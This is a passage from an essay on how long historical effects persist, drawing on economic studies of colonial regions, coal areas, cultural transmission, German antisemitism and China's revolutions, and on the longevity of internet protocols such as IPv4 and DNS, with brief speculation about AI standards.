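National comparisons also leave out differences between places under one government. *The Persistence of (Subnational) Fortune* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2013) compared states and provinces in 18 countries of the Americas. It matched each region's estimated population before Columbus with its income today, controlling for climate, soil, rivers and access to the sea.

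Within countries, the regions with the densest populations before colonisation tend to be richer now. Mexico City, which the Spanish built on the ruins of the Aztec capital, is the best-known case. The relationship was significantly negative only in Argentina and Chile. The overall relationship disappears when both income and density are in logarithms, and a few very dense regions could be influencing it.

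This is consistent with a reversal between countries. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo compared each region only with others in the same country, which removes the effects of anything those regions share, including national laws. Mexico City could be rich by Mexican standards while Mexican institutions kept the whole country poorer than it might have been. Across countries, they found a negative relationship, although it wasn't statistically significant. They also found that regions with more slavery are poorer today and that old advantages persisted less strongly there, as the institutional explanation would predict.

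But their figures raise a problem for that explanation. Before colonisation, the area that is now the United States averaged 0.39 people per square kilometre, and Argentina averaged 0.44. If sparse populations reliably led to secure property and broad political rights, the two countries should have ended up with similar institutions. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo suggest that other factors must matter, or that density determines institutions less closely than the theory requires.

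These local reversals often began with a change in transport. Spanish law used to require silver from Argentina's interior to go over the Andes to Lima. In 1776, Spain made Buenos Aires a capital and required trade to go through its port instead, and the old inland towns declined. In Colombia, Popayán, one of the most important colonial cities, lost its position to Cali between about 1878 and 1915, when a railway and then the Panama Canal connected Cali to world markets. Extractive institutions don't easily explain this shift, because Cali's region had a larger native population than Popayán's before the conquest and almost as many slaves per person.

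### How a leader can fall behind

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon showed in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) that even without bad institutions or a bad location, a country can lose its lead simply because it is good at the old technology.

In their model, producers improve with practice, and most of what they learn stays within their own country. The leading country has had the most practice, so its workers produce more and earn higher wages. Then a new method appears that will eventually be much better than the old one, but at first nobody has any experience with it. The following made-up numbers show what happens next.

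| | Leader, hourly wage of 10 | Follower, hourly wage of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method: output per hour | 10 | 5 |
| Old method: labour cost per unit | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| New method at first: output per hour | 8 | 8 |
| New method at first: labour cost per unit | 1.25 | 0.75 |

If the leader's firms switched to the new method, their cost per unit would rise from 1.00 to 1.25, so they keep the old one. The follower's firms could not compete before, but with the new method they can undersell the leader. As they practise, their output rises to, say, 20 units an hour, so they can pay a wage of 15 and still produce each unit for 0.75. By the time the leader's firms see how good the new method is, they would have to start at 8 units an hour against competitors who make 20.

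The result depends on old experience being of little use with the new method. If that experience let the leader start at 14 units an hour, the leader's cost would be about 0.71, and it would switch immediately and keep its lead. So a new technology can strengthen or undermine an existing leader, depending on how much of the leader's knowledge carries over.

Leapfrogging plausibly explains how industrial leadership passed from one rich country to another, as when the United States and Germany overtook Britain. It fits the colonial reversal less well. In the model, India's cheap labour should have helped it adopt the new methods early, but its industrial output per person fell. Low wages help little if people lack the security, capital or skills to start using the new technology.

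### The later decline of coal and steam regions

Early industrial regions could also lose their lead. Raphaël Franck and Oded Galor studied France in *Flowers of Evil?* (2021), using a survey from around 1840 that recorded steam engines in each department. Prosperous departments may have bought more engines, so Franck and Galor isolated the effect of steam with an instrumental variable, each department's distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, the northern town where a mine began using France's first commercial steam engine in 1732. Departments closer to the town adopted more engines, partly because the technology spread from there.

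French departments with more steam engines had higher incomes and faster growth in literacy in the following decades. By the early twenty-first century, they were poorer than comparable departments with fewer engines. Franck and Galor attribute the decline mainly to too little investment in education and a shortage of skilled jobs. They did not find that strong unions, high wages or trade protection explained it.

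Elena Esposito and Scott Abramson found something similar across Europe in *The European Coal Curse* (2021). Within the same country, former coal-mining regions now have incomes per person at least 10% lower than comparable regions that never mined coal. Lower education, passed from one generation to the next, accounts for much of the gap. There is also some evidence that people in these regions value education less.

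Conley and Kelly's warnings about neighbouring places apply to both studies, because coalfields lie in a few belts and distance from a single French town changes smoothly across the map. If the findings are right, an advantage in steam and coal lasted for some decades and then became a disadvantage, and the mines' effect on schooling lasted longer than the mines did.

### What industrialisation reset

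Natural conditions that favoured farming most clearly lost their economic value. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo found that fertile land helped to determine where people lived in the Americas before colonisation, but neither fertile soil nor a dense network of rivers predicts which regions have high incomes now. Expertise in one method of production could also lose its value, as it later did in the coal regions. A town on an important trade route could lose its advantage quickly when a new law or railway moved the trade elsewhere.

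Political institutions were much more durable. Acemoglu and colleagues found that former colonies with denser populations in 1500 had weaker limits on their rulers at independence. The relationship was at least as strong in 1990, after many of these countries had been through decades of industrial growth and several changes of government. Skills and habits that parents passed to their children, or that migrants took with them, also seem to have survived industrialization. Many densely populated places seem to have stayed that way too, though mainly relative to other places in the same country.

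The evidence doesn't show whether institutions or inherited skills mattered more, because the same settlers brought both. Either way, the effect on income did not change in step with the institutions or skills themselves. A law, for example, could stay much the same for two centuries while its effect on income went from slightly helpful to very harmful, so a persistence rate for the law would not have predicted the persistence of the income gap.

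## Does faster change make culture less durable?

If rapid change erases the effects of the past, customs should last longest where life changes least, and economists have found some evidence that they do. Fast change seems to weaken a custom when it makes the custom useless or brings in many newcomers who never learned it. But families have also kept their habits through a revolution intended to destroy those habits.

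### When is it worth copying the previous generation?

In many parts of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil dried maize in water with limestone or ash before they mash it into dough. This prevents pellagra, a disease that people get when they eat mostly maize and lack niacin. The cooks who kept up the custom got this benefit without knowing about it, by copying their elders, which was much easier than working out the right diet for themselves. Copying is less useful if the world has changed since the custom developed.

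Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, describe this trade-off with a simple model based on Rogers (1988). Everyone chooses once in their life between two actions. The action that suits the current environment has a payoff of β, and the other has −β. Learners find out which is which, but this reduces their payoff by κ, so they always end up with β − κ. Copiers avoid this reduction and do what a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. In each generation, a shock redraws the environment with probability Δ, with both states equally likely.

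A copier is sure to act correctly only if the chain of copying leads back to a learner and no shock has happened since. After a shock, the copied action is right half the time, so its average payoff is zero. Let x be the share of people who copy. The chance of copying a learner directly, with no shock in between, is (1 − x)(1 − Δ). The chance of copying a copier who copied a learner, with no shock in two generations, is x(1 − x)(1 − Δ)², and so on. Adding up all these chances and multiplying by β gives a copier's expected payoff:

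β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ))

This falls as x rises, because a society of copiers has few people checking whether its customs still work. Copiers become more common while they do better than learners and less common while they do worse, so x settles where the two payoffs are equal. Setting the expression equal to β − κ and solving for x gives:

x = (κ/β − Δ) / ((κ/β)(1 − Δ))

This holds when Δ is below κ/β. If shocks are more frequent than that, nobody copies.

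The value of x also determines how long an outdated custom lasts. When the environment changes, learners switch immediately, but copiers follow the old custom if the person they copy did. If everyone followed the custom before the change and the environment doesn't change again, a share x still follows it after one generation and x² after two.

| Cost of learning (κ/β) | Chance of a shock (Δ) | Share who copy (x) | Half-life of an outdated custom |
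|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 5.9 generations |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.2 generations |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | gone in one generation |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.2 generations |

Giuliano and Nunn do not apply their model to AI, but the last row illustrates what could happen if AI advice made learning easier. The environment is as stable as in the first row, but learning takes up a fifth of the payoff instead of half. That change alone reduces copying about as much as tripling the rate of shocks. If learning became easier and shocks also tripled, with κ/β at 0.2 and Δ at 0.3, nobody would copy.

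This illustration assumes that the advice is accurate and independent of tradition. An AI system trained on what earlier generations wrote might repeat their customs, and asking it would then be another way of copying them.

The model also describes where a society ends up, which could be very different from its initial reaction. In the basic version, x changes because people with higher payoffs have more children, which takes many generations. Copying could decline faster if people switched to learning after seeing that learners were doing better. The model also covers only choices that have a right answer, and it is less clear what a right answer would be for religious duties than for planting crops.

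### Testing the model with fourteen centuries of climate

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn used climate to measure how much the environment had changed between generations, because climate affected most of daily life and people had no significant influence on it before 1900. They calculated the average temperature in each of seventy 20-year generations from 500 to 1900, using other researchers' estimates from tree rings, ice cores, corals and sediments. Their measure of instability is the standard deviation of those seventy averages. They matched this measure to the traditional homelands of 1,292 ethnic groups, and used the languages people speak today to estimate an average for each country's ancestors.

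In the World Values Survey, people rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble someone who thinks tradition is important. Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more ancestral instability was associated with a score 0.20 points lower, which is 36% of the standard deviation in scores between countries. Between people from different ethnic groups in the same country, the same difference in instability was associated with a score only 0.08 points lower.

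Next, they tested whether old practices predict modern ones less well in countries where people's ancestors lived in less stable climates. The table uses their coefficients to compare a country one standard deviation below average instability with one that is one standard deviation above. A value of 1 means that past differences between countries survived in full, and 0 means that they disappeared.

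| Past practice and modern outcome | More stable ancestral climate | Less stable ancestral climate |
|---|---|---|
| Women's employment in 1970 and in 2012 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Women's traditional role in farming and their employment in 2012 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Polygamy, traditionally and today | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Cousin marriage, traditionally and today | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The first row has the same outcome at two dates, so we can estimate a half-life. Over 42 years, a share of 0.47 implies a half-life of about 38 years, and a share of 0.17 implies about 16 years. These half-lives are for differences between countries after controlling for income, continent and several historical conditions.

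The third test compared people born in the United States to immigrant families who lived in the same metropolitan area. About 32% of married daughters of immigrants had a husband from their mother's country of origin. A one-standard-deviation increase in the instability of that country's ancestral climate lowered this share by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered the share of people with foreign ancestry who spoke a foreign language at home by 3.1 points, from an average of 12%. Sons' education depended less on their fathers' education when the ancestral climate had been less stable.

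Giuliano and Nunn also studied Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada, who did not choose to migrate. In the US sample, 18% spoke an Indigenous language at home, and this share was about 12 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much the ancestral climate had varied between generations. In Canada, too, people whose ancestral climate had varied more used Indigenous languages less.

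The North American data are detailed enough to separate changes between generations from year-to-year changes. Unlike variability between generations, year-to-year variability made people more likely to keep their languages. Giuliano and Nunn suggest that erratic weather makes it harder to learn what works, which raises κ. AI could similarly push people back towards tradition if it made the world too confusing for them to tell which new practices worked.

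All these results link people's behaviour today to the climate their ancestors experienced up to 1900. If they are right, a willingness to abandon tradition is itself passed down, and lasts long enough to affect people born in American cities. A population used to centuries of stability might therefore keep its customs for some time after change speeds up.

Economic growth is closer than climate to the kind of change AI would bring. In the same survey data, a country with twice the income per person scored about 0.11 points lower on the importance of tradition. Giuliano and Nunn treat this as speculative, because caring less about tradition may itself make societies grow faster.

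### The dispute over the code

Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) replicated *Understanding cultural persistence and change* in a paper with the same main title, comparing the original's text with the code behind its results for individuals. They found 26 coding mistakes and could fix 14 with the available data. For example, the 1930 census had not asked Native Americans what language they spoke at home, and the code counted children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language when later censuses had not asked about them. After the fixes, nine of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. These figures come from the 2024 manuscript; *Economic Inquiry* published the replication in January 2026.

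The corrected estimates below also exclude people living outside identified metropolitan areas. More negative numbers mean a stronger effect of ancestral instability.

| Outcome | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters of immigrants marrying within their mother's country of origin | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| Speaking a foreign language at home, everyone with foreign ancestry | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Speaking a foreign language at home, people living with their parents | −0.77 | −0.43 |
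| How closely a child's use of a foreign language follows the mother's | −0.89 | −1.1 |
| Speaking an Indigenous language at home | −1.10 | −0.36 |

The result for foreign languages spoken at home disappears in the full sample, the one for Indigenous languages is no longer significant, and the marriage result hardly changes. Bertoli and colleagues describe the figure of −0.43 as insignificant in their text but mark it as significant at the 5% level in their table. The estimated effect of instability grows in the most direct test of persistence, which measures how much of their language parents pass on to their children.

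In *A Note on “Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change”*, a February 2024 response to an earlier draft, Giuliano and Nunn said that their published tables were correct and that their conclusions held up in the alternative samples. They objected most strongly to leaving out rural America. Many Indigenous people live there, and excluding rural areas shrinks the main sample by 65% and reduces the number of ethnic groups from 83 to 30. They conceded that some of the Indigenous language estimates weaken considerably in this smaller sample. When Bertoli and colleagues kept rural residents and made the other corrections, the Indigenous estimate was −1.29, slightly stronger than the original.

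The two sides also disagree about whether to include people with ancestors from places where English is an official language, such as India, Puerto Rico and the Philippines. Giuliano and Nunn point out that these groups traditionally speak other languages, which is a good reason to keep them. But Bertoli and colleagues found that the significance of the language result depends heavily on these groups, which make up less than 6% of the sample, so the result is weak evidence even if including them is correct.

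The replication did not test the comparisons between countries, including the half-lives of 38 and 16 years, but those comparisons could be misleading for a different reason. Climate instability varies gradually across the map and tends to increase with distance from the equator, and Conley and Kelly showed that this kind of pattern can produce false positives. Giuliano and Nunn control for distance from the equator, but this may not fully solve the problem. Their work is moderate evidence that instability over many generations weakens tradition, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

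### Antisemitism in German towns

Trade and rapid growth can also make life unstable, and *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) examines how they affected the persistence of antisemitism in German towns. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and people in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbors. The study identifies 325 towns that had a Jewish community both then and between the world wars. About 72% of them had a pogrom, a violent attack on the Jewish community, during the plague.

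Nearly six centuries later, the towns that had pogroms during the plague were more antisemitic than the others. In the 1920s, 8.2% of them had pogroms, compared with 1.1% of the other towns. The ratio between these percentages is very uncertain, because only 20 towns had pogroms in the 1920s, and 19 of them had also had one during the plague. But other measures differed too. In 1928 the Nazi Party won an average of 4.0% of the vote in the towns with a plague-era pogrom and 2.7% in the rest. The difference remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared towns that were typically about 20 miles apart.

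They combined votes, attacks, deportations and letters to a Nazi newspaper into one index of antisemitism, and checked where medieval pogroms predicted it less well. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the index was in towns that had a medieval pogrom than in similar towns that did not.

| Type of town | Difference in the index |
|---|---|
| Outside the Hanseatic League | 0.31 |
| Members of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading network | −0.13 |
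| Southern towns with average openness to trade | 0.38 |
| Southern towns one standard deviation more open | 0.08 |
| Population growth from 1750 to 1933 one standard deviation below average | 0.69 |
| Population growth one standard deviation above average | −0.18 |

The effect of the medieval pogroms had essentially disappeared in the northern trading towns and in the fastest-growing towns. The growth figures cover only 110 towns, mostly larger ones.

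Voigtländer and Voth think local hatreds persisted less in fast-growing towns mainly because of migration. These towns grew quickly because people moved in, and the newcomers' parents and grandparents had not passed those hatreds on to them. Before 1820, the Prussian migration rate was only about 2% per generation. If newcomers had arrived at that rate since 1350, around two thirds of a town's ancestry in 1820 would still have been local. Hatreds also persisted somewhat less in towns with more industrial jobs, but when Voigtländer and Voth separated industry from population growth, only growth had a significant effect.

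Factories changed towns partly by attracting workers. If AI systems do the work instead, a town's economy could change completely without many people moving in. Local attitudes might then last longer than they did in Essen or Berlin during industrialisation, even if the economy changed much faster.

The German case also shows a limit of the copying model, in which learners discover that a custom no longer works. A belief can survive a great deal of change if nobody tests it against experience. Many of these towns had few or no Jews for centuries, so most people had no contact with Jews that might have changed their minds. Rituals kept the hostility going. In the Bavarian town of Deggendorf, people celebrated a 1337 attack on the Jewish community every year until 1968.

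### Families after China's revolutions

China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that upheaval destroys culture. After taking power in 1949, the Communists redistributed landlords' property to poorer families. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, the government closed schools and universities, and campaigns attacked traditional customs and people from the old elite. The revolutions were meant to end inequality in wealth and education, and to stop parents from passing on their advantages.

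*Persistence through Revolutions*, by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, uses newly digitised archives, household surveys and census data to compare families that belonged to the elite before the revolutions with those that did not. In the short run, the revolutions made people much more alike, both economically and culturally. But the old pattern returned in the third generation. In the first version of the paper, the grandchildren of the pre-revolution elite earned 17% more than the grandchildren of other families.

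The families had lost their land and their privileged access to schooling, so neither could have preserved their advantage. Alesina and colleagues attribute its return to what parents and grandparents passed on at home. The grandchildren of the elite were more likely to believe that hard work leads to success, valued education more, and were less bothered by inequality. These attitudes could do little to raise anyone's income while the state prevented people from getting rich, but they became useful again after market reforms began in 1978.

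The elite's advantage seemed to vanish and then came back, like the effect of the Turkish invasions on Austrian towns. The Chinese revolutions had suppressed the elite's income advantage without removing the attitudes behind it. They changed the economy and the schools, but most children still grew up with their own parents. In fast-growing German towns, by contrast, many of the children had parents from somewhere else.

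## What does the early internet show about early choices in a fast-changing field?

Computing has changed much faster than the economies and customs described so far, but several design decisions from the 1970s and 1980s still determine how the internet works. They lasted mainly because thousands of independent organisations had to use the same design to reach each other. Companies and applications that each user could leave without waiting for others mostly faded, including some that once dominated the internet.

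### Four early choices that are still in use

The Internet Protocol sets the rules for addressing the packets of data that computers send each other. In 1976 its designers argued over how long an address should be, with proposals ranging from 32 to 128 bits. Vint Cerf ran the programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. By his account in the mailing-list discussion *IPv4 address length technical design*, he picked 32 bits in 1977 because the designers could not agree. He and his colleague Bob Kahn had guessed that perhaps 128 countries would build two national networks each. Eight bits could number those 256 networks, and the other 24 allowed about 16 million computers on each.

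Cerf thought of this as an experiment and expected to design a production version if it worked. "We sort of neglected that step," he wrote in *IPv4 address size debate* (2009). By 1980 some engineers already doubted that 32 bits would be enough, and one group proposed 64, as Ross Callon recalled in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*. The 32-bit version went ahead anyway, and nearly every network still uses it in 2026.

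The domain name system, which Paul Mockapetris designed in 1983, turns names such as example.org into addresses. At the top is a single list, the root, which shows who runs .org, and the operator of .org keeps a record of who runs example.org. Rival groups have set up other roots, but few people use them because their names work for only part of the internet. In 2026 there is still one main root, which now lists more than a thousand endings like .org.

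Networks find routes to each other with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Kirk Lougheed and Yakov Rekhter first drew up in 1989. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on without any built-in check that it is true. In 2008 a Pakistani telecom company trying to block YouTube in Pakistan announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours. Many networks now check announcements against signed records of who holds which addresses, but these checks are an optional addition. BGP carries more than a million routes for 32-bit addresses, according to Huston's *BGP in 2025* (2026).

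Email has a similar weakness. Jon Postel's 1982 mail protocol lets a sender write any return address, as on a paper envelope, so a criminal can send a message that seems to come from a bank. Engineers later added ways for the bank to publish which servers may send its mail, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use them. An early choice in the domain name system made this repair harder. One of the additions, SPF, had to store its list in a general text field because many domain name servers could not handle a new type of record, as Thomson and Pauly explain in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (2021).

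### The move from IPv4 to IPv6

The 32-bit protocol, called IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, but it faced a shortage long before there were that many computers. Addresses came in blocks of fixed sizes, so an organisation that needed more than 256 usually took a block of 65,536 and left most of it unused. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and by one forecast these medium-sized blocks would run out in 1994. This history comes from *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

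The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, responded by letting registries hand out address blocks of many sizes, which postponed the crisis by a decade or more. For the long term, in 1994 it chose a new protocol, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses.

IPv6 could not be compatible with IPv4 equipment. An IPv4 packet has exactly 32 bits for the sender's address and 32 for the receiver's, so a computer that understands only IPv4 cannot reply to one that has only a 128-bit IPv6 address. The plan was for every network to run both protocols until everyone had IPv6, and then to switch IPv4 off. According to Huston's *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025), nobody in the early 1990s imagined that the transition would take more than five years.

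For a long time, almost no one adopted IPv6. Software makers had no reason to support it until operating systems did, operating system makers had no reason to add it until internet providers offered it, and providers had no reason to offer it until people used it. Operating system makers moved first, which left IPv6 computers scattered across an IPv4 internet. Engineers tried to connect them by wrapping IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones, but one automatic method failed 20–30% of the time and another about 40%. When the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, hardly anyone had IPv6.

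Address sharing kept the internet growing. Suppose two laptops at home open the same website. The router replaces each laptop's private address with the household's one public address, and gives each connection a different port number, a 16-bit label. When a reply arrives, the router uses the port number to send it to the right laptop. An internet provider can do the same for many customers. Websites can share addresses too, because browsers now send the site's name when they connect.

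The main advantage of address sharing was that anyone could install it without waiting for anybody else. More than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, according to Huston's *IP Addresses Through 2025* (2026). The recent fall in second-hand address prices shows that pressure on the supply has eased. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and $45–60 at the end of 2021, but the average had fallen to about $22 by January 2026.

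Address sharing also made it harder to build applications that connect users directly, because a device behind a shared address can start a connection but can't easily receive one that another device starts. The designers had meant every device to have its own address, but keeping IPv4 meant giving that up across most of the internet.

Adoption of IPv6 has been slow but fairly steady. Google publishes the share of its users who connect over IPv6. The Google figures below come from CircleID's *Google’s IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch* (2016) and *2% of All Traffic to Google Now Over IPv6!* (2013), the Internet Society's *IPv6 usage hits 10%* (2016), Slashdot's *IPv6 Adoption Hits 32%* (2020) and Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*. APNIC tests users around the world with a script inside online adverts. Its figures for 2018 to 2022 come from Fioccola,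 Volpato and colleagues' *IPv6 Deployment Status* (2023), and its latest figure comes from its own *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026).

| Year | Google's users | Internet users in APNIC's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | under 1% (June) | 0.5% |
| 2013 | 2% (September) | |
| 2014 | 5.8% (end of year) | |
| 2015 | 10% (end of year) | |
| 2016 | 12% (June) | |
| 2018 | | 15.0% (January) |
| 2019 | | 16.5% (January) |
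| 2020 | 32% (May) | 24.3% (January) |
| 2021 | | 27.8% (January) |
| 2022 | | 29.5% (January) |
| 2024 | | over a third (October) |
| 2025 | 49.6% (June) | |
| 2026 | 50.1% (28 March) | 42% (April) |

The two series differ mostly because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. Both describe what ordinary users can do, which may not reflect traffic as a whole. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush objected that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle.

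In APNIC's data, the share of users without IPv6 fell from 99.5% in 2012 to 58% in April 2026, which implies a half-life of about 18 years for relying on IPv4 alone. Use of IPv4 has declined far less, because most people who gained IPv6 still use IPv4 as well. In 2024, APNIC extended the trend since 2020 in a straight line and found that all users would have IPv6 by late 2045. Even that date may be too early, since adoption in the United States had been flat since 2019.

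The early distribution of addresses has lasted too. The United States still holds 43.7% of all IPv4 addresses, or 4.67 per person, compared with 0.03 per person in India. Scarcity probably encouraged India to adopt IPv6, and 77% of its users had it in January 2022. But only 2% of users had it in Pakistan, which had equally few addresses per person. APNIC points to new companies such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, which could build around IPv6 from the start because they had no old network to protect.

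### Why the old protocol is hard to leave

A communication protocol becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. This can keep everyone on an old protocol even when a better one exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a network gets 1 point for each percent of the world's users it can reach with the old protocol, and 1.25 points with a slightly better new one. If 20% of users have moved and nobody can use both, a network gets 80 points by staying and 25 by moving. Moving becomes the better choice only once about 44% of users have already moved.

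Networks can avoid this leap by running both protocols, but then they have little reason to hurry. As long as nobody gives up the old protocol, a network that has only the old one can still reach everyone. If 20% of users have both, a network that adds the new protocol earns a bonus of 0.25 for each percent, or 5 points, but has to pay to install it. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so the real bonus was close to zero.

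Replacing old machines doesn't solve this problem. Owners replace their machines at different times, so each new machine has to work with older ones that are still running. The computers of 1983 are long gone, but each generation of machines has used the same protocol as the one before.

Equipment between the sender and the receiver makes change harder still. Firewalls and other devices often block traffic that their makers did not expect, a problem engineers call ossification. Thomson and Pauly found that unused parts of a protocol are the most likely to fail, because nobody notices the bugs. For example, every IP packet starts with a version number that should have made upgrades easy, but the number turned out not to work over Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, so IPv6 packets needed a separate label. The designers of IPv4 also reserved 268 million addresses, about 6% of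 the total, for future use. Engineers have never found a workable way to release them, partly because existing equipment rejects them.

Even rare failures can stop an improvement. TCP Fast Open would have made connections start sooner, but it was not deployed because a very small number of routes across the internet rejected it. To keep equipment flexible, some software now sends random, meaningless values so that devices that can't handle unfamiliar values fail early and their makers fix them. Thomson and Pauly say that this has helped in some cases but is unproven more generally.

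### Replacements that worked

IPv4 itself successfully replaced an earlier protocol. The ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, began with 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines. Huston's *IPv6* (2012) describes how its operators shut down every node on 1 January 1983 and restarted it with IPv4. The network was small and the US military paid for it, so one authority could make everyone switch on the same day.

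QUIC succeeded without such an authority. It does the work of TCP, a 1970s protocol that puts packets in order and resends lost ones, but it can start connections faster. Google developed it in the early 2010s, and the IETF made it a standard in 2021. Google ran both a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, so it could use QUIC between them and benefit immediately. QUIC packets travel inside an older format that most network equipment already lets through. QUIC encrypts nearly everything else, so the equipment can't read the details and come to depend on them. If a network blocks QUIC, the browser goes back to TCP and the page still loads.

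Encrypted web pages spread for similar reasons. In 2015 many websites still sent pages that anyone on the network route could read, but within about five years most page views were encrypted. A website could switch without waiting for others, because browsers already supported both kinds of page. A new non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, gave away the necessary certificates, and browsers began to warn people about sites without them.

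Neither of these changes required anyone to replace IPv4, because only the browser and the website had to agree on them. A new address format has to work in all the equipment between the two, but a company that owns all the equipment can make that change. Mitchell reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (2026) that large AI deployments can use up a network's private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power, so in November 2026 Google began to let customers run some AI machines on IPv6 alone. A translator connects these machines to services that still need IPv4.

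### Section 230 and the handover of the domain name system

Some early laws have lasted as well. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what a user had posted, because it moderated its message boards and was therefore like a publisher. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to reverse that ruling. The law does not treat websites as the publishers of what their users post, and it protects websites that remove posts in good faith.

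The Supreme Court struck down the same act's main limits on indecent material in 1997, but Section 230 was still in force on its thirtieth anniversary in February 2026. Congress narrowed it in 2018 for cases involving sex trafficking. Repealing it is difficult because a repeal needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, large companies have built their businesses on the rule, and its critics disagree about whether websites remove too much or too little. Network effects don't explain why it lasted, because Congress could end it with a single act. The rule was made for message boards and became far more important when billions of people joined social networks, much as the colonial institutions mattered more once industry arrived.

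Oversight of domain names did change. Since 1998 a Californian non-profit, ICANN, had managed the root under contract to the US government, which approved every change. The government let the contract expire on 1 October 2016, and ICANN has since answered to a community of companies, engineers, governments and internet users. The handover was politically difficult, and four US states sued to stop it, but the system kept its single root, nobody had to change any equipment, and users noticed no difference.

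### What disappeared

Unlike these examples, many early choices on the internet did not last, even when they were once dominant.

| Early feature | Position at its height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, a system of text menus | Rival to the web in the early 1990s | Almost disappeared by 2000 |
| Netscape Navigator | Leading browser in the mid-1990s | Support ended in 2008 |
| Internet Explorer | Over 90% of browser use in the early 2000s | Microsoft retired it in 2022 |
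| AltaVista | Leading search engine in the late 1990s | Closed in 2013 |
| AOL | Largest US internet provider around 2000 | Ended its dial-up service in 2025 |
| Fixed-size address blocks | The only way to allocate addresses in the 1980s | The IETF replaced them in the early 1990s |

Most of these were products that a person could stop using without asking anyone else. Gopher fits this explanation less well because it was a shared protocol. But early web browsers could also open Gopher pages, so people could move to the web gradually without losing access to them. A shared standard is therefore likely to last only if leaving it cuts people off from something they need.

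The decentralised internet also faded, although the protocols behind it survived. A few large companies now deliver most content from servers close to users. In the comments on APNIC's 2024 article, a reader blamed address sharing, which makes it hard for users to connect directly. Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, shared the reader's disappointment but attributed the change to companies responding to customers and competing for a strong position in the market. He also argues in the article that cheap storage and computing made it worthwhile to keep copies of everything near users. If he is right, the internet might have become about as centralised with 128-bit addresses from the start. So the choice of 32-bit addresses has lasted, but we can't tell how much it affected who controls the internet.

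### Which AI standards could last in the same way?

AI models are more like browsers than like IPv4, since a customer can often switch to a better one without waiting for anyone else. The closest parallel to the early protocols is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. It could become hard to replace, because tool makers want to support the protocol that most AI systems use, and AI developers want to support the one that most tools use. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for communication between AI agents, could become hard to replace for the same reason.

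The Model Context Protocol began with a gap similar to email's, because its first version had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a tool. Its developers added one within months, while there were still few users to coordinate. Like QUIC, the protocol runs between two pieces of software, so replacing it would not require new equipment across the internet. AI agents could also write the code to translate between an old standard and a new one. That would make switching easier, but it could also help people tolerate an inferior standard for longer, as address sharing did with IPv4.

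The internet is too young to show whether any such standard could last for centuries. IPv4 has been in general use for almost 44 years. If the risk of replacement is the same every year, a choice with a half-life of ten years has only about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so IPv4's survival is some evidence against very rapid decay. But it hardly helps to distinguish a half-life of 50 years from one of 5,000 years, since the chance of lasting that long is 54% with the first and 99% with the second. The example also has the same selection bias as the published persistence studies.

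## Should persistence be counted in years or in generations?

IPv4 has lasted almost 44 years, which isn't long for a law or a city. But if a computer lasts about five years, the protocol has lasted through eight or nine generations of the machines that run it. Effects may fade mainly because the people or machines that carry them are replaced, and some of the effect is lost each time. In that case, time matters only because it brings more replacements.

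AI could make handovers much more frequent. A human generation takes about 25 years, while a company might replace an AI model after six months. More frequent handovers would reduce persistence, but AI could also make each handover more accurate, which would increase it.

### The turnover formula

A turnover is one replacement of the carriers of an effect, and G is the number of years between turnovers. Fidelity per turnover, written ρ, is the share of the effect that survives each one. After n turnovers a share ρⁿ is left, so:

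half-life = G × ln(0.5) / ln ρ

If ρ is 0.9, half the effect is gone after 6.6 turnovers. That takes about 164 years if turnovers are 25 years apart, but 3.3 years if they are six months apart.

| Fidelity per turnover (ρ) | Turnovers to lose half | Half-life at 25 years each | Half-life at six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 years | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 164 years | 3.3 years |
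| 0.99 | 69 | 1,720 years | 34 years |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 173,000 years | 3,500 years |

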